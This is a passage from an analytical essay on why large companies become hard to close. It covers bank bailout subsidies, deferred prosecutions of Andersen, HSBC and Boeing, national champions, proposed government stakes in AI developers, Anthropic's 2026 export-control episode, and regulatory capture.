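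The subsidy has probably shrunk since the crisis. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) estimated how close each of the largest American banks was to insolvency and compared that with what its lenders charged. At the same risk of insolvency, large-scale borrowing cost the banks about 170% more after the crisis than before. The main evidence is the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against default, from 2001 to 2022. This description of the evidence comes from the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest banks and favors the paper's conclusion.

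A 170% rise means lenders now charge 2.7 times as much for the same d. If L has not changed, the formula above implies that (1 − r) has also grown 2.7 times. Since (1 − r) can't exceed 1, it was at most 0.37 before the crisis. Lenders must therefore have expected a rescue in at least 63% of defaults, even if they expect none today. The 60% in the example was, if anything, low for a giant bank in 2006.

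The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 points the other way. It was only the sixteenth-largest bank in the country, but regulators protected all of its depositors, including those far above the insurance limit. They did not protect its shareholders or bondholders. Depositors at mid-sized banks may now expect more help than they did before, regardless of what bondholders at the largest banks expect.

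### Why companies fight designation

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the crisis, created a council of regulators that can designate a nonbank financial company as important to the stability of the whole financial system. Companies have tried hard to avoid this designation, even though it could suggest that the government would rescue them.

Designation puts a company under the Fed's supervision, exposes it to stricter capital rules, and makes it write a resolution plan for its own failure. It gives the company no right to public money. The council designated only four such companies: AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and MetLife in 2014. By the end of 2018, none of them was still designated.

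MetLife, a life insurer, sued to overturn its designation as systemically important. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation because the Financial Stability Oversight Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into trouble and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. MetLife's shares rose about 5% that day, so investors evidently saw the status as a burden.

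GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, shrank instead. The government had guaranteed tens of billions of dollars of its debt during the crisis. After its designation, GE Capital sold most of its businesses, cut its assets by more than half and relied less on short-term loans. The council released it in June 2016. This case is more encouraging for anyone worried about entrenchment, because the rules made size expensive and the company chose to get smaller.

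The implicit guarantee could be valuable even though MetLife fought its designation. If lenders expect a rescue with or without the label, MetLife loses nothing by shedding the label and the rules that come with it.

### Arthur Andersen and deferred prosecution

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had about 28,000 employees in the United States. It audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an enormous fraud, and its staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes the plea talks that preceded the charge as contentious. Clients began leaving as soon as the firm was charged, and a jury convicted it in June. Federal rules bar a convicted firm from auditing public companies, so Andersen gave up that work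 by the end of August.

The Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction in 2005, when little of the firm was left. O'Connell and Patry explain in *Andersen v. U.S* that the jury instructions had misstated the law on witness tampering.

Many prosecutors and defense lawyers concluded that a criminal charge could destroy a company and put thousands of innocent people out of work. Prosecutors increasingly turned to deferred prosecution agreements, in which they file a charge but put it on hold for a few years while the company pays a penalty, admits the facts and reforms itself. If the company complies, they drop the charge. In a non-prosecution agreement, they promise not to pursue a charge.

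Supporters of deferred prosecution say that the government can obtain reforms without the cost of a trial and without another collapse like Andersen's, while critics object that the whole bargain takes place outside the courts (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019). *Does Conviction Matter?* adds a practical argument in favor. A conviction can require an agency to stop dealing with a company, whereas a deferred prosecution often lets the agency decide whether exclusion would do any good.

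Federal courts sentenced 252 organizations in 1996 and 99 in 2018, according to Woll (2021). Such sentences were always rare, and most of the organizations were small, so the decline can't all be due to deals with large companies.

### HSBC and Boeing

HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, admitted in 2012 that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American arm. It paid $1.9 billion and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. The Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2016) later investigated the decision to defer prosecution. Matthews's *Too Big To Prosecute* reports that the staff concluded Attorney General Eric Holder had overruled a recommendation from within his department to prosecute, because senior officials feared the effect on the financial system. The staff belonged to the party opposing Holder's,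 but they relied on internal Treasury documents. Holder had also told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute.

That fear now looks exaggerated. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to evading American sanctions, paid $8.9 billion and stayed open. Regulators suspended some of its dollar business for a year but let it keep its licenses. They could have assured HSBC that it would keep its licenses too.

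Boeing's case took longer. Prosecutors accused the company of deceiving federal regulators about flight-control software on its 737 Max airliner. In crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people, faulty readings from a single sensor caused the software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. In January 2021 the government charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, less than a tenth of it as a criminal penalty and the rest as compensation.

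In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight. That May the government found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a proper program for preventing fraud, according to the timeline in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal over its arrangements for an independent monitor.

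The next deal, in May 2025, had no guilty plea and no independent monitor. Boeing promised another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and the government asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. He did so on November 6, 2025, though he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". *Boeing won’t face a criminal conspiracy charge* (Yamat and Stengle, 2025) reported his view that a court can't block a dismissal merely because it disagrees about the public interest. Victims' families appealed. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three Fifth Circuit judges held that they had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal itself. The court declined to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

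The evidence that prosecutors acted out of fear of the company's collapse is weaker for Boeing than for HSBC. Experts told Fortune (2025) that a conviction could have endangered Boeing's status as a federal contractor, and Boeing builds military aircraft as well as airliners. But prosecutors cited the risk of losing at trial, a reason O'Connor found unconvincing because Boeing had already confessed. Boeing had also been willing to plead guilty in 2024, so its own lawyers apparently thought it could survive a conviction.

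### What happened to convicted companies

Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, used a database of organizational convictions compiled by the law professor Brandon Garrett to trace every publicly traded company convicted from 2001 to 2010, and found none that had failed because of the conviction. A draft of the paper, described in Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, covered 51 companies. Of these, 36 were still trading on the same exchange under the same name, 11 had merged or sold themselves on favorable terms, and 4 had failed for other reasons.

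This is good evidence that most large companies survive a conviction, but prosecutors had chosen which companies to convict. If they offered deferred prosecution to the companies most likely to collapse, the ones they convicted would have been more likely to survive. *Crime and Punishment* points to banks and drug makers as businesses that a conviction can cripple. Andersen was a partnership, so a study of publicly traded companies would not have included it.

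Markoff allows for much of this by proposing that prosecutors ask whether a conviction would threaten the company's core business. A conviction threatened Andersen's because the firm sold trust in its signature, needed official permission to audit, and had clients who could hire another auditor within weeks. An oil company can still sell the same oil after a guilty plea. Samuel Buell, a law professor who worked on the Enron prosecutions, says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* that BP and the engineering company Siemens survived being called criminals, while Andersen was already badly damaged when prosecutors charged it.

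People also tend to overstate the harm from Andersen's collapse. The research group CEPR (2013) disputed the claim that it left 28,000 people without work, because Andersen's clients still needed accountants and the firms that won their business presumably hired more. Employees still went through a painful upheaval, and the number of giant accounting firms fell from five to four. Regulators have since had reason to worry about losing another, so Andersen's collapse made the remaining firms harder to dissolve.

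Under Markoff's test, an AI developer would probably survive a conviction because it doesn't need an auditor's permit or a banking license. The main danger would be losing government contracts. Andersen's case would therefore be a poor reason for prosecutors not to charge an AI developer.

### OpenAI and the "backstop"

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop" to help finance the chips in AI data centers. She meant a loan guarantee, which would have made an implicit promise explicit. After a public outcry, Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI,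 said there would be no federal bailout.

Leicht argues that the remark hurt OpenAI. A company gains from merely seeming too big to fail, since partners sign deals more readily and politicians hesitate to withdraw support. The impression helps most when nobody mentions it, and Friar's remark forced the White House to deny it. Leicht also doubts that the government would rescue OpenAI, because the company employs few people compared with a car maker, other companies could use its data centers, and voters dislike AI.

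Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was not satisfied with Altman's denial. In a January letter to him, she pointed out that he had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centers but not for the industry. The previous October, OpenAI had asked the White House for wider tax credits and for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing, including equipment for the electricity grid. Warren compared OpenAI's spending commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years with its annualized revenue of $20 billion. She also asked how much government guarantees would cut OpenAI's borrowing costs, the same kind of saving as the $600 million in the bank example.

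Much of the debt belongs to other companies. Warren cites almost $100 billion that OpenAI's partners, including Oracle and the data center company CoreWeave, had borrowed to build for it. Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, told Axios how trouble at OpenAI might spread. Companies would order fewer chips, and chips already serving as collateral for billions of dollars in loans would lose value. If the borrowers then defaulted, lenders would hold collateral worth much less than they had lent. Even so, Singh did not expect the government to rescue OpenAI.

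Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who helped design the Obama administration's response to the 2008 crisis, thinks the comparison between AI companies and banks is wrong. "They're not banks," he said in an interview reported by Harikrishnan (2025) in *OpenAI’s Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble*. Banks owe money that depositors can demand at any moment, and in 2008 they and their lenders held mortgage securities that everyone had believed to be safe. Furman expects the end of an AI boom to look more like the dot-com crash of 2000, which led to a shallow recession. He advises OpenAI part-time on labor issues, but his conclusion doesn't help a company that might want a rescue. He also opposes government stakes in technology companies because he thinks they imply a bailout later.

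Furman is persuasive about AI companies but less so about their lenders. By November 2026, California senator Schiff was warning in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026) that banks, insurers, private credit funds and pension funds were all financing the boom, often through structures that hide who would bear the losses. Like Schiff, Asad Ramzanali draws a comparison with 2008 in Washington Monthly's *Get Ready for the AI Crash* (2026), noting that a problem in housing became a general crisis because of how financial firms were connected. Any rescue would therefore more likely go to lenders than to OpenAI. The government could protect a bank that had lent against chips while OpenAI went through bankruptcy.

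A resolution by two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, takes account of this. The text, which Casar (2026) submitted in October, would put the House on record against special help for insolvent AI firms and for financial firms exposed to them. AI companies would reorganize or close through ordinary bankruptcy, and financial firms would go through the resolution process Congress has already created for them.

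The resolution would bind nobody. *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026) explains that the Dodd-Frank Act already forbids the Fed to rescue a single failing firm, but that the Fed can still set up a lending program open to many firms if the Treasury secretary approves, without a new vote in Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, so a binding limit is now possible, and Waters is in line to chair the committee that would write it. Until Congress passes one, lenders have the same reason to doubt politicians' promises that they had in 1984. Schiff's advice to reduce risky debt before a crisis would do more to convince lenders that the government would refuse a rescue, because refusing would then do less damage.

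A government can also help companies without announcing a rescue. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, borrow law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and protection from competition. Their examples of covert bailouts are a bill to speed up data center construction, which the Senate passed in November 2026, and a White House push to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Calling faster permits a bailout is a stretch when the companies are still raising money easily. The liability limits matter more here, because a large damages award is one of the few ways a court could bankrupt an AI company without anyone asking to dissolve it.

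The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which designated MetLife as systemically important, could not designate OpenAI. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the council designate only companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets tied to financial activities. An AI company could therefore gain an implicit government guarantee without the supervision that gave GE Capital a reason to shrink.

### Debts and customers

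The argument about AI bailouts is mostly about how much investors and lenders would lose if a company could not pay its debts. The danger to customers is that the service might stop. A company can pose either danger without the other. Lehman's failure froze credit markets, but few ordinary people used its services. In February 2024, hackers disabled Change Healthcare, which processes about 15 billion medical transactions a year. Its parent company had plenty of money, yet pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals went weeks without being paid.

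Customers of AI companies seem fairly well protected for now because they can switch. The Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn't have been more wrong* reports Furman's argument that rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with freely available models, makes changing supplier easy. That is true for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters, but switching would be harder for a hospital that has spent a year testing one model on its records. If a leading developer closed suddenly, its rivals also might not have enough computers to serve all the customers who switched at once.

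Bankruptcy can deal with a company's debts while its service continues, as it did at General Motors, if someone pays for electricity and staff in the meantime. Dissolving a company as punishment is harder. An attorney general might want to close a developer that is profitable, owes little and has broken the law repeatedly. Selling its assets would repay its lenders, but its customers would still need another provider.

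## National champions and state protection

A government may refuse to let a company close even when nobody expects its collapse to spread to other firms. A national champion is a firm that a government protects because it believes the firm serves national interests, such as defense or a lead in an important technology.

One way to tell a champion from a firm that is merely too big to fail is to watch how officials react to a foreign buyer. In September 2008 Barclays, a British bank, bought most of Lehman's American business within days of the bankruptcy, and U.S. officials did not object. They wanted to stop the panic and cared little who owned the business. But when Japan's Nippon Steel offered about $14 billion for U.S. Steel, which was in no danger of sudden collapse, President Joe Biden blocked the sale in January 2025 on national security grounds. Some firms are both, such as General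 Motors in 2009, which was a huge employer with a long chain of suppliers and also a symbol of American industry.

### How governments protect a company

The most direct method is state equity, where the government buys shares in the company. The money may keep the company alive, and the treasury would then lose money if the company closed.

A golden share gives its holder a veto over specified decisions, often with no right to profits. When British governments sold state companies in the 1980s, they introduced golden shares, mainly to prevent foreign takeovers. The European Union's top court has since struck down several golden shares as barriers to investment.

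Governments also protect companies by buying what they make. In 2016 the French train maker Alstom planned to stop building trains at Belfort, where it had employed people since the nineteenth century. With an election seven months away, the government ordered fifteen high-speed trains for a line where they could not run at full speed.

With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a lender if the company can't. Unlike the implicit guarantee that big banks enjoy, it usually has a limit and a fee.

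Competition authorities can help create a national champion by allowing a merger they would normally forbid, so that the combined firm can compete with foreign rivals. The merged firm is harder to close because its customers have one fewer alternative.

A company can win protection from legislators by spreading its suppliers across electoral districts. Rockwell's B-1 bomber had subcontractors in 48 states. President Jimmy Carter cancelled production in 1977 anyway, but test flights continued and Ronald Reagan revived the bomber in 1981.

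### Rolls-Royce and Lockheed

In 1968 Rolls-Royce, Britain's main maker of aircraft engines, agreed to supply engines for a new Lockheed airliner at a fixed price. Development cost far more than planned, partly because the engine's light carbon-fibre fan blades failed when engineers tested them against bird strikes. By early 1971 the company was going to lose money on every engine it delivered, and on February 4 it went into receivership.

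Edward Heath's Conservative government had declared months earlier that it would not prop up failing companies. But the Royal Air Force and many foreign air forces flew on Rolls-Royce engines. Parliament quickly passed a law allowing the government to buy the engine business, which went into a new state-owned company called Rolls-Royce (1971) Limited. The car business stayed with the receiver, who later sold it. The new company had never signed the Lockheed contract, so it could negotiate a higher price.

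Heath could truthfully say that he had let Rolls-Royce fail, but the engine factories stayed open because the state itself had created a successor company. General Motors went through something similar 38 years later.

Britain would continue with the engine only if Lockheed survived to buy it. Lockheed, a major defense contractor, was also short of cash, and Congress had to decide whether to guarantee $250 million of its bank loans. The Senate approved the guarantee by 49 votes to 48 in August 1971, and Lockheed eventually repaid the loans. The British government sold Rolls-Royce to private investors in 1987 but kept a golden share that limits foreign control.

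### Alstom and the Siemens merger

In 2003, Alstom had a worse problem than the Belfort factory. It had bought a power-plant business whose large gas turbines turned out to be faulty, and repairs were costing it billions of euros. France wanted to buy almost a third of the company immediately. The European Commission, which polices state aid in the European Union, objected that the purchase would be hard to undo if it later proved illegal.

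The Commission approved a revised rescue in July 2004. France took about 21% of the shares and had to sell them within four years, a deadline that kept the state from becoming a permanent owner. Alstom had to sell businesses that brought in about a tenth of its revenue. In 2006 the construction company Bouygues bought the state's shares for about €2 billion, well over twice what France had paid.

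When Germany's Siemens wanted parts of Alstom in 2004, the French government resisted. By 2017 it supported a merger of the two companies' rail businesses. French and German ministers argued that Europe needed a champion large enough to compete with CRRC, China's state-owned train maker.

The European Commission blocked the merger of Siemens's and Alstom's rail businesses in February 2019. It found that the deal would reduce competition in signalling and very fast trains, and that CRRC, China's state-owned train maker, was unlikely to sell such trains in Europe in the foreseeable future. Two weeks later the French and German economy ministers proposed letting national governments override some merger decisions, but the rules did not change. Alstom bought the rail business of Canada's Bombardier instead. As in this case, a good question to ask about any champion is whether the foreign rival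 actually competes in the market where the company wants protection.

### U.S. Steel and Intel

President Donald Trump allowed Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel in June 2025 in return for a golden share, which pays no dividend. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, move jobs abroad, cut promised investment, or close plants before agreed dates.

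That September U.S. Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick warned the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and the company reversed its decision. The government could now stop the owners of a healthy company from closing part of their business, a decision owners can ordinarily make themselves.

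The chipmaker Intel was a weaker company. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Two weeks later, Tan still had his job and the government was taking a stake of about 10% in the company. The government paid $20.47 a share using $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded but not yet paid out, so Congress didn't have to pass a law or find new money. The blogger betterthanrandom, in *Wind of change*, put the share price at about $120 in 2026, nearly six times what the government paid.

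The government's shares carry votes, which it agreed to cast with Intel's board on most matters, so the same post is slightly wrong to describe the stake as having no voting rights. The government also received an option to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. That makes it more expensive for Intel to sell the factories, the part of its business that matters most to national security.

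These were two of many such deals. The Miami Herald counted nearly a dozen companies in which the government had invested since Trump returned to office, several of them in critical minerals. *The Shareholder's Brake*, by scenarica, describes a new habit in Washington of owning what it wants to steer.

### Political connections and bailouts

*Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (2006), by Mara Faccio, Ronald Masulis and John McConnell, is the standard evidence on whether political ties bring rescues. It covers 450 politically connected firms in 35 countries from 1997 to 2002. A firm counted as connected if, for example, a senior officer or large shareholder was a government minister or a member of the national parliament. The economists matched each firm with an unconnected one of similar market value in the same country and industry, and looked for government bailouts.

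Governments bailed out 51 of the politically connected firms (11.3%) and 20 of the others (4.4%). The gap was larger in countries whose governments were receiving help from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. Among bailed-out firms, the connected ones performed worse, both at the time and afterwards. This fits the idea that politicians rescued weaker businesses because of who ran them.

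The study can't show that the connections caused the bailouts. The 11.3% combines the chance that a firm gets into trouble with the chance that a government then saves it. Faccio has found elsewhere that connected firms carry more debt, perhaps because banks lend to them more readily, so they may need rescuing more often. Two firms of the same size and industry can also differ in how many voters they employ. A politician might join a company's board because the company is important enough for the state to save.

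Personal ties also differ from champion status. U.S. Steel would have mattered to Biden and Trump whoever sat on its board. The study is therefore good evidence that politics affects rescues, but it doesn't estimate how much safer a champion is than other firms.

### Proposed stakes in AI companies

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. In July the Financial Times reported that the company had offered the US government 5% of its shares, a stake that The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* valued at about $42.6 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. OpenAI would give the shares to a fund loosely modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. Other large AI companies would contribute too.

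Trump had already told reporters on June 5 that a public stake in the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" and would almost make Americans partners in them (Axios, 2026). He also said the country was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep that lead. Some of the companies had not heard about the idea beforehand, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). A few days later, Trump predicted that the companies would agree (The Star, *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'*, 2026).

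Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further, imposing a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes Sanders's aim of using voting shares and equal representation on each board to block harmful decisions. Altman told Sanders privately that he supported public equity but could not accept 50%, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). David Sacks called the bill a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, 2026).

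Anthropic has been more guarded. In July a source told the Reuters reporters Freifeld and Alper that the company had not discussed a stake with the administration, and Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing among the measures that might be needed if AI causes unprecedented unemployment. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a clip posted by the journalist Rupar (2026) that the government and the public need "a stake". He added that this was why Anthropic had supported regulation, so he seems to have meant a say in decisions more than shares. *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) likewise reported that he favored joint governance over sole government control.

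OpenAI may want Americans to share in its profits. It may also want allies in Washington, as a host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested. The Next Web describes the 5% stake as a hedge against a larger one that Congress might impose. All three explanations could be true, and under any of them the stake would give officials a new reason to keep OpenAI in business.

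### The China argument

Companies and officials often argue that restricting an American AI developer would help China. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). An analyst quoted in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) similarly said that broad export restrictions could push innovation offshore "while China advances".

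The national champion argument is stronger for AI than it was for trains, because Chinese companies already offer models to the same foreign customers. But it supports continuing American AI development, which several American companies do. If a court closed one of them, the others could hire its researchers and buy its computers. The argument is a reason to protect a particular company only if that company is well ahead of the rest or rivals would take a long time to absorb its staff and equipment.

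Officials can also use rivalry with China as a reason to restrict a company, which is what happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

### Anthropic's withdrawn models

On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive covering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive required a license before any foreign national could use them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it disagreed with the decision but would comply.

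The government was worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards to get help with hacking. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, writes that media reports traced the concern to researchers at Amazon, which is both one of Anthropic's largest investors and a competitor. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

Lutnick cited a law on emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep exports from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that lawyers were surprised because the department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely did not count as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it the power to regulate such use. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's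 Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called the use of export law unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

One of Anthropic's customers sued, but Anthropic chose to negotiate, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). On June 26 the government let a group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

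New York's failed attempt to dissolve the NRA took about a year and a half to reach a ruling, while a letter shut off Anthropic's best products in an evening, without a hearing. Anthropic still existed and its older models still worked, so this was closer to losing a license than to being dissolved. It is also weak evidence of what would happen if customers had come to depend on a model, because Fable had been on sale for less than a week.

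Being a government supplier had already proved to be limited protection for Anthropic. The company refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, DW reported. The designation restricts military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers. Just Security noted speculation that the dispute also explained why the export order had singled out Anthropic, but this is unproven.

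The damage to Anthropic's value seems to have been temporary. Investors valued it at nearly $1 trillion in June, and by November it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its first public share sale. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitude could cost it revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

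### When a state owner can close a firm

The government could interrupt Anthropic's business without owning any shares. Whether owning shares would also let it close a company depends on the rights that come with them.

| The government's hold | Can it stop the owners closing the firm? | Can it close the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Small passive stake (Intel) | No | No |
| Golden share (U.S. Steel) | Yes, for the plants and dates in the agreement | No, because a veto can only prevent a decision |
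| Full ownership (Rolls-Royce after 1971) | It is the owner | Yes, by voting for it |
| Large contracts (the Pentagon and Anthropic) | Only by paying enough to keep it going | Only if the firm can't replace the income |
| Export controls (Anthropic) | No | It can stop a product, but the company remains |

State owners sometimes close companies on a large scale. After German reunification, a government agency, the Treuhandanstalt, took over about 12,000 East German businesses and liquidated roughly 3,700 of them. Most were losing money, and the new government had no attachment to the old one's industrial plans. A state owner has much less reason to close a profitable company.

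A gift of 5% of OpenAI's shares would be worth about $125 to each American. That is too little to make voters defend the company, and the shares would carry too few votes to close it. Sanders's office estimates that his fund could eventually reach $7 trillion, or about $20,000 a person. If it did, a president who closed a leading AI company would be cutting every voter's dividend.

The Sanders plan would also make dissolution legally difficult. Dissolving a Delaware company normally requires a majority of its board, so if the government held half the seats, either the government or the other directors could block dissolution. Officials could stop dangerous decisions, as Sanders wants, but they would still need a court or a new law to end the company if the other directors objected.

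A government might be able to get full control of a company cheaply. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, starts with a company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Seizing them all would cost $200 million in compensation, while seizing 51% would cost $102 million and still bring control. At Anthropic, two special shares together control the board but carry no claim on profits. The government could try to seize only those two and pay far less than $1.4 trillion.

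Courts might well reject this, and the president would probably need Congress's approval. Porcaro points out that the remaining shareholders would have a better claim for compensation if the government shut Anthropic down than if it kept the business running. Even a government that took control to close the company would therefore have a financial reason to keep it open.

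## Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Capture can protect a firm from dissolution without drawing much attention, because officials only have to do nothing. A regulator whose budget comes from fees that a company pays can also have a financial reason to keep that company open, even if it owns no shares in it.

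### Stigler's argument

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He began with the state's power, which no company has, to tax people and forbid them to do business. An industry can profit from that power if the state pays it subsidies, keeps out new competitors, fixes prices or suppresses rival products, such as margarine, which butter producers wanted suppressed.

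Stigler next assumes that a few companies share the gains from such rules while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. Suppose a licensing rule costs each of 10 million households $2 a year, and five companies share the $20 million. Each company gains $4 million a year and can afford lobbyists to defend the rule, but a household would lose more than $2 worth of time just by reading about it.

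Politicians need votes and money to stay in office. The five companies can offer both, through donations and employees who vote with their jobs in mind, and they ask for the rule in return. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves the industry.

He tested this on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits, and farmers with trucks wanted high ones. States with more farm trucks allowed heavier trucks. So did states where railroads carried freight over long distances, which trucks of that time could not do cheaply.

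Later events fit the theory less well. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although most of the companies involved fought to keep the rules that protected them.

Stigler's reasoning about rules applies even more strongly to dissolution. If a court closed a firm that overcharged 10 million households by $2, each household would save $2, while the owners would lose their whole business.

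### How agencies age

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that agencies go through a life cycle. Years of public anger lead a legislature to create an agency, which at first regulates the industry aggressively but with little experience. Then the public loses interest. The agency hears mostly from the companies it regulates, and its staff learn to avoid fights with them. In old age, it defends the industry's existing arrangements until a scandal forces a change.

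Bernstein based this on a handful of federal commissions, and not every agency follows the pattern. Still, the pattern is a reason to be careful about judging a new regulator of AI-run firms by its first few years.

### What counts as capture

People often call any decision that pleases an industry capture. But officials may adopt a rule that companies like because it is a good rule, because they made a mistake, or because voters elected a government that prefers light regulation. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask for much more evidence. Someone alleging capture has to show:

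1. what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute it;
2. that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's;
3. that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

The shift must also be consistent or repeated, so one favor is not enough. Even then, capture may be weak, meaning the regulation still does more good than harm.

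Stigler mostly had in mind companies that want rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter also describes corrosive capture, in which companies get officials to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. A firm trying to avoid dissolution needs only corrosive capture.

### How companies influence officials

The most familiar way firms influence regulators is through the prospect of a job. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But job prospects can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues reported in 2015 that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers than those who stayed, perhaps because they wanted to show how good they were.

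Regulators also depend on companies for information. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, and key officials did not know how powerful its flight-control software had become. An agency in this position can make a bad decision without intending to favor the company.

Officials may come to see the world as the industry does. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture and attributes it to the status of the industry's people and the time officials spend with them. It is the hardest channel to prove, since the officials believe what they say and are sometimes right.

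Money from fees is much easier to measure, and one American agency depended on it completely.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, had failed. The agency was part of the Treasury, but its funding came from fees that thrifts paid twice a year. Each fee depended on the size, condition and complexity of the thrift's portfolio, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

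The Office of Thrift Supervision enforced its rules aggressively in its early years. In 1992 it froze the assets of Kaye Scholer, a law firm that had represented a failed thrift, and demanded $275 million. The firm settled for $41 million within a week. In 2003 the agency's director, James Gilleran, posed for photographers beside industry lobbyists, holding a chainsaw over a stack of banking regulations.

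A lender could choose its regulator by choosing its type of charter, so the OTS could lose a lender's fees without closing it. The OTS advertised the thrift charter in its *Annual Report* for fiscal 2007, which printed a letter from an executive who called the charter "the best operating charter in the banking industry".

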